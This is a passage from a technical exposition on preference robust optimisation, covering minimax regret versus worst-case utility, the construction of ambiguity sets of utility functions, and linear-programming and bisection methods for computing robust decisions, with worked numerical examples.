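Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, proposed this rule for software that recommends products to users who have given only rough information about their tastes. They justify it by imagining an adversary who sees the recommendation and then picks any utility function consistent with what the user has said. The rule minimises the harm the adversary can do. The largest regret is an upper bound on how much the user could gain if the software knew their tastes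 exactly. When it is 0, the recommendation is optimal under every function in U, so further questions are pointless.

With all increasing concave functions in U, normalised at 0 and 100, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Sure 45 or an even chance of 100 | Sure 1 or a 99% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected utility | gamble (0.5 against 0.45) | gamble (0.99 against 0.01) |
| Lowest certainty equivalent | sure 45 (45 against almost 0) | sure 1 (1 against almost 0) |
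| Smallest maximum regret | sure 45 (0.05 against 0.5) | gamble (0.01 against 0.98) |

A client who takes the sure 45 gives up at most 0.05 in utility, which happens if they are risk-neutral. A very risk-averse client who takes the even chance gives up almost 0.5. In the second choice, the sure sum has the larger possible loss. Only the regret rule gives sensible advice in both cases, because it is based on how much utility the client would lose by each mistake.

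Regret still depends on the scale of the utility functions. Take the earlier bets A (an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 50) and B (an even chance of gaining 50 or losing 15), and suppose λ lies between 1 and 1.955. If a gain of x has utility x for every λ, the largest regret is 9.2 for A and 7.5 for B, so the adviser recommends B. If instead a loss of 50 has utility 0 and a gain of 100 has utility 1 for every λ, the largest regret is 0.047 for A and 0.050 for B, so the adviser recommends A. Measuring regret as a difference between certainty equivalents would remove this dependence.

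Regret can also be harder to compute, because the best alternative changes with the utility function. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, use each criterion to choose which questions to ask before making a recommendation. Their exact method for worst-case utility works with any set of options, while the one for regret requires options that can be listed one by one. They apply their methods to a homeless services agency choosing from a list of policies for allocating housing. The two criteria can also lead to different questions, so the adviser should choose a criterion before the interview starts.

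### Options that nobody chooses

Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the recommendation even if nobody would recommend the new option. Suppose λ lies between 1 and 2.5 and a gain of x is worth x. A third bet, K, offers an even chance of gaining 200 or losing 125. The value of each bet falls in a straight line as λ rises, so each bet's regret is largest at one end of the range.

| Bet | Value at λ = 1 | Value at λ = 2.5 | Largest regret without K | Largest regret with K |
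|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | −12.5 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| B | 17.5 | 6.25 | 7.5 | 20 |
| K | 37.5 | −56.25 | – | 62.5 |

Adding K to the list changes the adviser's recommendation from B to A, although K has by far the largest regret. Decision theorists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a similar case, in which a player who minimises regret is indifferent between three of four actions, but has a single best choice once one of the three is removed. This never happens with rules that maximise a worst-case expected utility, because the value they give to one option does not depend on the others.

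The problem is hard to avoid with any rule based on regret. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) considers decisions whose costs depend on an unknown scenario, which corresponds to the unknown utility function here. If a decision has the lowest cost in some scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitably designed option. The paper also shows that every rule using only regrets violates independence, unless it amounts to minimising expected cost under some fixed probabilities for the scenarios. A seller who knew an adviser used minimax regret could therefore influence the advice by adding products to the list.

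Defenders of minimax regret reply that it satisfies a weaker and more reasonable condition, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) takes from the economist Jörg Stoye. Roughly, adding options that are never strictly best cannot change the choice among the others. For example, an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 60 is worse than A for everyone, so adding it changes nobody's regret. *Maximin Safety* (2015) concludes that minimax regret is immune to the decoy effect, in which people start to favour an option because a clearly inferior version of it is also offered.

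K is the best bet for a client with λ below 1.33, so it is not a decoy of this kind. Once K is available, recommending B to a client with λ = 1 gives a regret of 20 rather than 7.5, and the adviser can reasonably take that into account. This defence works if the list contains the options the client really has, but it is much weaker if the list reflects which funds the adviser happened to look at.

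### Is so much pessimism justified?

A more general objection is that any rule that looks only at the worst case can be too conservative. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) describes excessive conservatism as a primary concern about PRO when the ambiguity set is large. Hu and colleagues, in their work on preferences that vary at random, give the example of a shopper, Hannah, who wavers between two jackets. One of her two utility functions gives jacket A 0.9 and the other gives it 0.4, while both give jacket B 0.5. The worst-case rule therefore recommends B. But if Hannah's past purchases suggest that the function favouring A is at least as likely as the other, A's average utility is at least 0.65, and Hu and colleagues consider A the more reasonable choice.

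Minimax regret also recommends A, since choosing A costs Hannah at most 0.1 and choosing B could cost her 0.4. *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (2020) notes a common belief that regret makes robust decisions less conservative. In Hannah's case it does so without any probabilities for the two functions. (Another remedy, which a later section covers, puts a budget on how far the utility function may depart from what the client's answers suggest.)

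Armbruster and Delage defend the worst case partly because it leads to tractable problems. For a given lottery, expected utility is a weighted sum of the unknown numbers u(x), and each of the client's choices between lotteries puts a linear restriction on the same numbers. Linear programming can therefore find the worst-case function. Certainty equivalents are less convenient, because they involve the inverse of u, but the adviser can test one sum t at a time. The worst-case certainty equivalent is at least t exactly when the expected utility of the lottery is at least u(t) for every u in U. Averaging over the functions in U would also be easy to compute, but it requires probabilities the adviser may not have. Although tractability is a good reason for an analyst to study the worst-case rule, it does not give the client a reason to follow it.

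They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their own place in it, and argued that they would judge each set of rules by its worst-off position. In PRO, the functions in U correspond to the positions, and the adviser doesn't know which one the client occupies.

The analogy supports the worst-case rule only under some conditions. Rawls thought the rule suitable when people have no sound basis for probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives with intolerable outcomes. Someone deciding whether to risk their home may meet these conditions, but someone choosing between two similar funds usually doesn't. Rawls also compared positions by goods that everyone wants, such as income and liberties, whereas the functions in U have no natural common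 unit. Real people live in the worst-off positions of a society, but only one function in U is the client's, and nobody suffers a low value under the others. The analogy is closer when the functions belong to different members of a family.

### When the client is the cautious one

Caution over a set of utility functions may also describe how people behave without an adviser. In *Caution and Reference Effects*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024) use it to explain the endowment effect, the tendency to demand more money for giving up a good than one would pay to get it. The usual explanation is loss aversion, since a seller sees giving up the good as a loss.

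The model extends cautious expected utility from money to bundles of money and goods, counted as changes from a reference point. A person has a set of continuous, strictly increasing utility functions with value 0 at the reference point, and values each lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent in money across these functions. For any two bundles, some sum of money must be large enough to compensate for the difference under every function. The main results also rely on a symmetry assumption, which separates caution from loss aversion. For each function v in the set, the set must also contain a function v′ that treats gains as v treats losses, so that v′(x) = −v(−x).

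Suppose someone is unsure whether a mug is worth 1 dollar or 2, and weighs gains and losses equally. When buying, their worst case is that the mug is worth 1, so they pay at most 1. When selling, their worst case is that it is worth 2, so they ask for at least 2. In general, the buying price is the lowest that any function in the set gives, and the selling price is the highest. Under symmetry, the selling price is therefore never below the buying price, and it is strictly higher whenever two of the functions give different values for either price.

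This guarantee requires symmetry. Without it, the endowment effect can disappear if every function gives losses less weight than gains, unless the good's value is uncertain enough. For example, suppose losses weigh λ times as much as gains and a mug is worth either 1 or 2 as a gain. The buying price is then 1/λ and the selling price is 2λ, so the endowment effect persists if λ is above about 0.71. At λ = 0.8, the person pays at most 1.25 to buy the mug and accepts no less than 1.60 to sell it.

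The model separates loss aversion for risk, meaning the refusal of even bets with equal gains and losses, from the endowment effect. If the set of functions is symmetric, a cautious person never strictly prefers such a bet to nothing, and strictly refuses it if at least one function in the set values the gain and the loss differently. The person with the mug values the gain and the loss equally under both functions, so they are indifferent to even bets but still show an endowment effect. Other symmetric sets produce loss aversion for risk without an endowment effect.

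Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point to evidence that the endowment effect and loss aversion for risk are separate. Researchers found no positive relationship between the two in four large representative samples, although two earlier studies of narrower samples had found a mild one. The endowment effect is also strongest for unfamiliar goods and disappears for tokens with a known money value, as one would expect if it comes from doubt about what a good is worth. But the model cannot combine risk aversion for likely gains with risk-seeking for unlikely ones, a pattern that prospect theory explains by the way people weigh probabilities.

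They also answer the objection that the approach is too pessimistic. The set contains only the functions that the person finds plausible, which may be close together. One can, for example, choose a central function u and replace every v in the set with (1 − γ)u + γv, where a small γ makes the person only mildly pessimistic. In the choice between bets A and B, with λ between 1 and 2.5 and a central value of 1.2, the person would switch from A to B once γ exceeded about 0.18.

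This reply helps an adviser less than it helps the theory. In PRO, the size of U usually reflects how little the adviser knows, and the client may have no doubts at all. A cautious client's answers already reflect that caution. Suppose a client wavers between λ = 0.4 and λ = 2.5 and always acts on the lower certainty equivalent. Because a higher λ never gives a higher certainty equivalent, this client makes the same choices between money lotteries as someone whose λ is 2.5. An adviser who builds U from this client's answers and then takes the worst case over U guards against the same doubt twice.

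## How is the set of utility functions built from what is known?

An adviser builds the ambiguity set by starting with every increasing function on the range of possible outcomes, then removing those that conflict with the client's answers to questions or with assumptions about the curve's shape or steepness. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024), for example, keeps only the functions that are increasing, normalised, concave, limited in slope and consistent with the decision maker's stated preferences.

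### One answer and the curves it leaves

Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 100, with u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, and the client prefers a sure 50 to a 60 per cent chance of 100 (otherwise nothing). The gamble has expected utility 0.6·1 + 0.4·0, so

$$u(50)\ \ge\ 0.6$$

An adviser who knows only that u is increasing learns little from this. Every amount above 50 has a utility of at least 0.6, but the utility of an amount below 50 could still be anything from 0 to 1.

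If the client is also risk-averse, the same answer restricts the whole curve. A concave curve never dips below the straight line between two of its points, so u lies on or above the line from 0 at 0 to 0.6 at 50, and on or above the line from there to 1 at 100:

$$u(x)\ge 0.012x\ \ (x\le 50),\qquad u(x)\ge 0.2+0.008x\ \ (x\ge 50)$$

The only upper limit on u(x) so far is 1, because a very risk-averse client might value a sure 1 almost as highly as 100. An answer in the other direction lowers this limit. If the client prefers a 70 per cent chance of 100 to the sure 50, u(50) is at most 0.7. Below 50, u(x) is then at most 0.4 + 0.006x, which is the line through 0.7 at 50 and 1 at 100. If the curve rose above this line at some amount below 50, a straight line from that point to 1 at 100 would pass above 0.7 at 50, and so would the curve, which cannot lie below that line. A similar argument from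 the other end gives a limit of 0.014x above 50, until that reaches 1 at about 71.

| Amount | Increasing, first answer | Concave, first answer | Increasing, both answers | Concave, both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 75 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |

The set is smaller than these ranges alone would allow, because a concave curve's height at one amount limits its height at others. For example, a curve that reaches the upper limit of 0.55 at 25 has to run straight from there to 1 at 100, so its height at 75 is 0.85.

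### Shape

In the sets that Armbruster and Delage proposed, u is increasing and either concave, S-shaped or prudent. The slope of a concave function falls as the amount rises. The function is also prudent if its slope falls more and more slowly, which for a smooth function means that the third derivative is never negative.

In terms of choices, a prudent person would rather face an unavoidable risk when they are well off than when they are badly off. Suppose a client has an even chance of 40 or 60 and must accept a coin toss for plus or minus 20 in one of the two cases. Taking the toss at 60 leads to 40 with probability ¾ and 80 with probability ¼. Taking it at 40 leads to 60 with probability ¾ and 20 with probability ¼. Both lotteries average 50 and have the same variance, and risk-averse people can disagree about them. Everyone who is prudent finds the first at least as good, which means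 that

$$u(80)-3u(60)+3u(40)-u(20)\ \ge\ 0$$

All these shapes are easy to state in terms of the increments of u, the amounts by which it rises from one breakpoint to the next. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* describes a utility function by these increments. With equally spaced breakpoints, u is increasing if no increment is negative, and concave if each increment is no larger than the one before. It is S-shaped if the increments increase up to the reference point and decrease after it. A concave u is prudent if the drops from one increment to the next get smaller. Normalisation makes the increments add up to 1.

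The same paper argues that an adviser often has no reliable information about the shape of u. Researchers have reported people whose curve is concave, then convex, then concave again, and even an adviser who knew this about a client would usually not know where the curve turns. The paper therefore assumes only that u never falls, to avoid the bias of imposing the wrong shape. But without concavity, two answers about 50 leave the utility of 25 almost undetermined, as the table shows.

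### Answers and ranges

Any choice between two lotteries gives a constraint of the same kind as u(50) ≥ 0.6. If the client prefers lottery W to lottery Y, and these give outcome xᵢ with probabilities wᵢ and yᵢ, then

$$E[u(W)]-E[u(Y)]=\sum_i (w_i-y_i)\,u(x_i)\ \ge\ 0$$

Each answer about which of two lotteries is preferred gives a constraint that is linear in the unknown utilities, however curved u is, because the probabilities are known. How much of the set of utility functions an answer rules out depends on the two lotteries, and selecting them well is a problem in itself.

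Liu, Chen and Xu (2021), in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, code each answer as +1 if W is preferred, −1 if Y is preferred and 0 if no preference is given, then multiply both sides of the inequality by the code. A 0 turns the inequality into 0 ≥ 0, which rules out no utility functions. Indifference would require the two expected utilities to be equal, so an adviser who records "I can't say" as indifference rules out almost the whole set, even though the answer gave no information.

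Clients can also give a range for a certainty equivalent. Xu and Guo (2019), in *Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, present an example from Hu and Mehrotra, in which a lottery pays 2 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. The investor would rather play than accept 0.16 or less in cash, and would rather have the cash if it is 0.24 or more. With u(0) = 0 and u(2) = 1, the lottery has expected utility 0.25, so

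$$u(0.16)\ \le\ 0.25\ \le\ u(0.24)$$

The investor doesn't have to judge offers between 0.16 and 0.24, where the choice is hard. On a graph, this answer means that the utility curve must reach a height of 0.25 somewhere between those two amounts. The two answers about a sure 50 instead restricted the curve's height at a single amount to between 0.6 and 0.7.

### Limits on slope

A Lipschitz bound limits how steep u can be anywhere:

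$$|u(x)-u(y)|\ \le\ L\,|x-y|\quad\text{for all } x,y$$

On the scale from 0 to 100, the average slope is 0.01, so L = 0.02 limits the slope to twice the average. This excludes the concave functions that rise almost to 1 at once and then stay nearly flat. Those functions caused the lowest-certainty-equivalent rule to rank a sure 1 above a 99 per cent chance of 100. With L = 0.02, utility cannot reach 0.99 below 49.5 units of money, so the gamble's certainty equivalent is at least 49.5 under every function in the set.

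Analysts often choose the slope limit L for mathematical reasons. It helps make the set compact, so that a worst-case function exists, and it bounds the error from replacing smooth curves with piecewise linear ones. Analysts can hardly ask a client for L directly, and a limit chosen for convenience may exclude the client's own utility function. The function √x/10, used earlier as an ordinary example of risk aversion, is infinitely steep at 0 and so violates every Lipschitz bound. With L = 0.02, every function in the set gives a sure 9 a utility of at most 0.18, while √x/10 gives it 0.3.

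### Facts about a random target

Hu and Mehrotra read expected utility as the chance of reaching a random target ζ with distribution function u, which lets them put many kinds of information into one form. Each fact becomes a condition

$$\int \psi_j(t)\,du(t)\ \le\ c_j$$

where ψⱼ is a known function and cⱼ a known number. The integral is the average of ψⱼ(ζ), so the condition puts a ceiling on an average. Sets defined in this way are called moment-type, because the moments of a random quantity are the averages of its powers.

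To convert a query, let F be a lottery's distribution function. If the target is t, the lottery misses it with probability F(t), ignoring exact ties. A client who prefers B to A must therefore have a target that B misses no more often than A does:

$$\int \big(F_B(t)-F_A(t)\big)\,du(t)\ \le\ 0$$

Let B be the sure 50 and A the 60 per cent chance of 100. If the target is below 50, B never misses and A misses with probability 0.4, so B's probability of missing minus A's is −0.4. If the target is above 50, B always misses and A still misses with probability 0.4, so the difference is 0.6. The condition is that 0.6 times the chance of a target above 50 is at most 0.4 times the chance of a target below it. The chance of a target above 50 is therefore at most 0.4, which again gives u(50) ≥ 0.6.

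Other facts have equally direct translations, here for outcomes from 0 to 100.

| What the adviser knows | Constraint on u | Meaning for the target |
|---|---|---|
| The even chance of 100 has a certainty equivalent between 30 and 40 | u(30) ≤ 0.5 ≤ u(40) | its median is between 30 and 40 |
| A random amount, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, has expected utility between 0.6 and 0.7 | the average height of u is between 0.6 and 0.7 | its mean is between 30 and 40 |
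| The client is risk-averse | u is concave | its density never rises |
| The slope is at most 0.02 | Lipschitz bound | its density is at most 0.02 |

The second row follows from a general relation that Hu and colleagues use to elicit moments. The mean of the target, measured from the lowest outcome, equals the length of the range times one minus the expected utility of a uniformly distributed outcome. John, their investor with one dollar, estimates this expected utility at between 0.5 and 0.55 for outcomes between 0 and 2, so his target has a mean between 0.9 and 1. He also estimates an expected utility between 0.75 and 0.8 for an outcome whose density rises linearly from zero across the same range, so the mean of his squared target is between 0.8 and 1.

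Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018), in *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions*, note that the framework also covers upper and lower limits on u itself and on its slope at chosen points. Because all these kinds of information take the same form, an analyst can prove results for all of them at once. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Utility Preference Robust Optimization with Moment-Type Information Structure*, use this to bound how much the set can change when the elicited numbers are slightly off, and how much the optimal value and the recommended decision can change as a result.

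### Sets built around a reference function

Sometimes the adviser has a good guess at the client's utility function, from past choices or published averages, and wants to allow for its being somewhat wrong. Hu and colleagues do this with a band on marginal utility, the slope of u. If u_# is the reference function, the set contains every u with

$$\rho_1\,u_\#'(x)\ \le\ u'(x)\ \le\ \rho_2\,u_\#'(x)$$

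where ρ₁ is between 0 and 1 and ρ₂ is at least 1. With ρ₁ = 0.5 and ρ₂ = 2, the slope may be anything from half to twice the reference slope.

If the reference is √x/10, it rises by 0.5 between 0 and 25 and by another 0.5 between 25 and 100. Under the band, u rises by at least 0.25 over each interval. The two rises add up to 1, so u(25) lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The same calculation puts u(50) between about 0.41 and 0.85, and the client's preference for a sure 50 over the 60 per cent chance raises the lower limit to 0.6. A function in the band need not be concave, because its slope can rise and fall between the limits. An adviser who wants concavity has to add it separately, as Hu and Mehrotra do.

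A band this wide allows for a lot of doubt about loss aversion. Suppose the reference curve is twice as steep just below zero as just above it, so that λ, the ratio of the two slopes, is 2. A function in the band can be half as steep as the reference for losses and twice as steep for gains, or the reverse, so λ can range from 0.5 to 8.

Hu and Stepanyan (2015), in *Reference-Based Almost Stochastic Dominance Rules with Application in Risk-Averse Optimization*, limit the distance between the curves themselves. Their set contains the normalised functions of a given shape for which

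$$\Big(\int (u(t)-u_{ref}(t))^2\,\mu(dt)\Big)^{1/2}\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

The weights μ add up to 1 and let the adviser give some amounts more importance than others. Another condition caps u at a fixed multiple of the reference, which rules out functions that jump at the lowest outcome. When ε = 1, the distance condition has no effect, and the rule becomes ordinary stochastic dominance.

Hu and Stepanyan compare two tickets to show the effect of a smaller ε. The first gives a 99 per cent chance of 2 dollars and otherwise nothing, and the second gives one cent for certain. Stochastic dominance cannot rank the first above the second, because the set of all risk-averse functions includes the thousandth root of x/2, which gives the cent a utility of 0.995. If the reference is the square root of x/2 and all amounts have equal weight, that function is about 0.41 away from the reference. Hu and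 Stepanyan calculate that the first ticket is better under every function in their set if ε is at most 0.398.

They also suggest a way to choose ε. The analyst shows the investor a list of one-dollar tickets with decreasing chances of paying 2 dollars. For each ticket, the analyst computes the largest ε at which every function in the set favours buying it over keeping the dollar. If the investor buys the first three without hesitation but hesitates over the fourth, ε is set to the value for the third. This assumes that the investor hesitates because they doubt the reference function, but the bet may be hard to judge simply because it is close to break-even. Buying a ticket with an 85 per cent chance of paying also shows that u(1) is at most 0.85, which the analyst could use as an ordinary query constraint.

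Liu and colleagues measure distance in other ways. The Kolmogorov distance is the largest vertical gap between two curves, and the Kantorovich distance amounts to the area between them. For √x/10 and the straight line x/100, the largest gap is 0.25, at x = 25, and the area is about 16.7. A set based on area restricts the curve's overall height but hardly restricts a kink, since a steep piece can be so short that it adds almost no area. Without a slope limit, even a small set of S-shaped functions therefore includes functions with every value of λ, when λ is defined by slopes. This has a large effect on choices between very small bets, but little effect when the bets are 50 or 100.

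### Scale and convexity

Shape conditions and query constraints still hold when u is multiplied by any positive number. So without normalisation, the set would contain 0.001u for every u it contains, and the lowest expected utility of any lottery of gains would approach 0. Slope limits, bands and distances have no meaning until the scale is fixed. The same problem arises in a related model, the optimised certainty equivalent, which adds a sum of money taken now to the expected utility of what remains. Wu and Xu (2022), in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, point out that u and 100u describe the same person but lead to completely different decisions in that model, so they replace the sum of money with its utility.

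The range between the two fixed outcomes must also include every possible outcome. Suppose a new fund could pay 200, and the adviser therefore sets u(200) = 1. The client's choice of the sure 50 then implies only that u(50) ≥ 0.6u(100), with u(100) unknown. Because u is concave, u(100) is at least 0.5, so u(50) is at least 0.3.

Analysts also want the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Conditions that are linear in u guarantee this. For example, if two functions both assign the sure 50 a utility of at least 0.6, so does any average of them. Hu and Stepanyan's set is convex too, because an average of two functions is no further from the reference than the more distant of the two. Over a convex set, a search for the worst-case function can't end at a function that is only the worst among its neighbours. Hu and colleagues also rely on convexity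 to convert the search into an equivalent problem that is easier to solve.

Some natural sets are not convex. The average of two power functions with different exponents is not a power function, so the set of power functions with exponents between 0.5 and 0.9 does not contain all the averages of its members. S-shaped functions form a convex set if they all turn at the same point, but the average of two that turn at different points can have several turns. The adviser can add the missing averages to such sets without changing the worst case or the unanimous ranking.

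### Too wide, or wrong

Hu and colleagues prove that the best worst-case value falls at a decreasing rate as the adviser moves step by step from a small convex set to a larger one that contains it. For example, let each function in the set be (1 − κ)√x/10 + κv, where v can be any normalised concave function and κ measures the amount of doubt. The worst-case utility of a sure 45 is 0.671 − 0.221κ, while that of the even chance of 100 is always 0.5. The best worst-case value therefore falls until κ reaches about 0.77, where the adviser switches to the gamble, and stays at 0.5 after that. The decline slows because each option's worst-case utility changes linearly with κ, and the adviser can switch to options that lose less as doubt grows.

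A set that leaves out the true function fails differently, because its worst-case value guarantees nothing. Liu and colleagues show the trade-off in choosing the set's size when the set is a ball around a guess. If the guess is a distance d from the true function and the ball has radius r, every function in the ball is within d + r of the true function. Shrinking r tightens this bound, but once r is smaller than d, the ball excludes the true function.

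A set that is too narrow is sometimes empty, which at least alerts the adviser to a contradiction. John's reference curve gives the uniformly distributed outcome a utility of about 0.59, although he put it at no more than 0.55. Hu and colleagues found no function that fitted both the curve and his estimates until they widened the band.

A wrong assumption about the shape of u may not contradict any of the client's answers. Suppose a client needs 50 to pay a bill, so that u(25) is only 0.1 while u(50) is 0.6. The client is content to take the sure 50 over the 60 per cent chance of 100, which is consistent with a concave curve. An adviser who assumes concavity concludes that u(25) is at least 0.3 and recommends a sure 25 over a 29 per cent chance of 100. But the sure 25 has utility 0.1 for this client, and the gamble has expected utility 0.29. An adviser who assumed only that u is increasing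 would have allowed for u(25) being as low as 0 and recommended the gamble.

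## How is the best decision computed for a risk-averse person?

If a client is risk-averse, an adviser can compute the robust choice exactly by solving a linear program. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknown numbers, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those numbers. The ambiguity set contains infinitely many utility functions, so a computer cannot check them one by one. But each option has a least favourable concave function made of straight segments that meet only at amounts named in the queries, so a short list of numbers can describe it.

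### From infinitely many curves to a few numbers

Armbruster and Delage, in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, split the search into two parts. Let y₁ < y₂ < … < y_N be all the amounts that appear in the queries, together with the worst and best outcomes, and let αⱼ = u(yⱼ). Suppose for now that the adviser knows these N utility values. They determine whether u fits the client's answers, because each query involves only the utilities of the outcomes in its two lotteries. The function u can then be any increasing concave curve through the points (yⱼ, αⱼ).

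Of all the concave curves through the fixed points, the one that joins each point to the next with a straight line is lowest at every amount. It therefore gives any option the lowest expected utility possible for those points. The adviser then only has to find the least favourable values α₁, …, α_N.

The client from the last section has u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, and prefers a sure 50 to a 60 per cent chance of 100. The fixed points are at 0, 50 and 100, and the only unknown value is u(50), which is at least 0.6. On the lowest curve, a sure 45 has utility 0.9·u(50), because 45 is nine tenths of the way from 0 to 50. Its worst-case utility is therefore 0.54, reached when u(50) = 0.6. An even chance of 100 or nothing has utility 0.5 under every function, so the robust choice is the sure 45. Without the client's answer, the sure 45 had a worst-case utility of 0.45 and the adviser recommended the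 gamble.

Here one curve is the least favourable for every option, but this is not always the case. Suppose the client has instead said that an even chance of 30 or 60 is better than a 60 per cent chance of 100. Then u(30) + u(60) is at least 1.2, and a lower value for one amount may require a higher value for the other. The least favourable curve for a sure 30 has u(30) = 0.4 and u(60) = 0.8, while for a sure 60 it has u(30) ≈ 0.49 and u(60) ≈ 0.71. The adviser therefore has to search over the values separately for each option.

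### The program

To put both parts of the search into one program, we need a linear description of the lowest curve. The curve's height at a payoff t is the lowest value that a non-decreasing straight line can take at t while staying on or above all the fixed points. The program can therefore give each payoff its own line and minimise the line's height at that payoff.

Let there be M scenarios with probabilities p₁, …, p_M, and let hᵢ be the payoff of the option in scenario i. The line for scenario i has slope sᵢ and intercept cᵢ. For query k, let d_kj be the probability of yⱼ in the lottery the client preferred, minus its probability in the other lottery. The worst-case expected utility is then

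$$\min_{\alpha,s,c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,(s_i h_i + c_i)$$

subject to

$$s_i y_j + c_i \ge \alpha_j,\quad s_i\ge 0 \qquad \text{for every scenario } i \text{ and amount } y_j$$

$$\sum_{j} d_{kj}\,\alpha_j \ \ge\ 0 \qquad \text{for every query } k$$

$$\frac{\alpha_2-\alpha_1}{y_2-y_1}\ \ge\ \dots\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha_N-\alpha_{N-1}}{y_N-y_{N-1}}\ \ge\ 0,\qquad \alpha_1=0,\ \alpha_N=1$$

The top row of constraints keeps each line above the fixed points, and the next row makes the values fit the client's answers. The last row makes the curve increasing and concave and fixes its scale. Without the concavity condition, the solution could include values that fit the answers but lie on no concave curve.

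The program has N + 2M unknowns and a little over M × N constraints. For example, suppose there are 50 scenarios, and each of 80 queries compares a new sure sum with a gamble between the two extreme outcomes. Then N is 82, and the program has 182 unknowns and about 4,300 constraints, which is small by current standards.

### The dual, and the choice of x

So far the program evaluates one given option. The adviser wants the option with the highest worst-case value, so the task is to maximise over x the minimum value over utility functions. Adding x to the program's unknowns fails, because the value must be maximised over x but minimised over the other unknowns. The objective would also no longer be linear, because the payoff hᵢ depends on x and multiplies the unknown slope sᵢ.

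Armbruster and Delage avoid both problems by using the dual. Every linear program that minimises has a dual program that maximises, with one variable for each constraint of the original. When the original has a solution, the two optimal values are equal. The dual of the program above, with x now among the unknowns, is

$$\max_{x\in X,\;b,\;\pi,\;q,\;r}\ b$$

subject to

$$\sum_j \pi_{ij}=p_i,\qquad \sum_j \pi_{ij}\,y_j\ \le\ p_i\,h(x,\xi_i)\qquad \text{for every } i$$

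$$\sum_i \pi_{ij}\ =\ R_j(b)+\sum_k q_k\,d_{kj}+\sum_l r_l\,e_{lj}\qquad \text{for every } j$$

where π, q and r are not negative. R(b) is the reference lottery with probability b of the best outcome. The numbers e_lj come from the concavity condition. They describe small changes that every risk-averse person accepts, such as moving probability from two neighbouring amounts to one between them without changing the average.

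Solving the dual amounts to searching for a proof that x is at least as good as the reference lottery R(b), which gives a chance b of the best outcome. In each scenario, π replaces the payoff with a lottery over the amounts y₁, …, y_N whose average is no higher than the payoff. No risk-averse person prefers that lottery to the payoff. The adviser must be able to reach the resulting lottery from R(b) through exchanges that the client has approved (the q terms) or that all risk-averse people approve (the r terms). The optimal b is the highest chance for which such a proof exists.

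A risk-averse client finds a sure 45 at least as good as a lottery that pays 50 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, since both average 45. The client has also said that a sure 50 is better than a 60 per cent chance of 100. Replacing the 50 in the lottery with that gamble gives a 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 chance of 100, so the sure 45 is at least as good as that chance. The original program reached 0.54 by finding a utility function that gives the sure 45 this value, and the dual reaches it by showing that no function in the set gives a lower one.

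The dual variables also measure how much the result depends on each answer. Here q is 0.9, so if the client's true threshold is 0.58 rather than 0.6, the worst-case utility of the sure 45 falls by 0.9 × 0.02, to 0.522. The recommendation would change only if the threshold were below about 0.556. An adviser can use these numbers to decide which answers to check again.

In the dual, x appears only in the payoff h(x, ξᵢ), and no unknown multiplies it. A portfolio's payoff is a weighted sum of the amounts invested in each stock, so it is linear in x. If the limits on the portfolio are also linear, a single linear program finds both the best x and its worst-case value. If h is concave but not linear in x, the program is no longer linear but is still convex, which keeps the search manageable.

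Suppose the client can put a share x of their money into the safe option, which pays 45 on the whole amount, and the rest into the gamble. The payoff is 100 − 55x if the gamble wins and 45x if it loses. With u(50) = 0.6, the worst-case utility is 0.5 + 0.05x when the higher payoff is at least 50, and 0.6 − 0.06x when it is lower. The best share is 10/11, or about 91 per cent, which gives a worst-case utility of 0.545, slightly better than the 0.54 from the safe option alone.

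At that share, the client receives exactly 50 if the gamble wins, because the worst-case curve bends only at 50, the amount in the query. The model treats the client as risk-neutral between breakpoints, so the best portfolio often has a payoff that falls on a breakpoint. The exact share therefore depends a good deal on which question the adviser asked. If the query had been about a sure 55, the recommended split could have been different for the same client.

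### Certainty equivalents by bisection

To maximise the worst-case certainty equivalent, Armbruster and Delage test one sum of money t at a time. An option passes the test for t if its expected utility is at least u(t) under every function u in U. To check whether any option passes, the adviser adds t to the breakpoints, subtracts u(t) from the objective and solves for x as before. Some option passes exactly when the best worst-case difference between expected utility and u(t) is at least 0.

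An option that passes at one sum also passes at every smaller sum, because u is increasing. The adviser can therefore use bisection, which tests the middle of the remaining range and discards half of it. Suppose the option is an even chance of winning 100, and the client has given both answers from the last section. Those answers imply that a sum t of up to 50 has a utility of at most 0.4 + 0.006t. The gamble has expected utility 0.5, so it passes at t when 0.4 + 0.006t is at most 0.5.

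| Sum tested | Highest possible utility of the sum | Result for the gamble | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7 | fails | 0 to 50 |
| 25 | 0.55 | fails | 0 to 25 |
| 12.5 | 0.475 | passes | 12.5 to 25 |
| 18.75 | 0.5125 | fails | 12.5 to 18.75 |
| 15.63 | 0.494 | passes | 15.63 to 18.75 |

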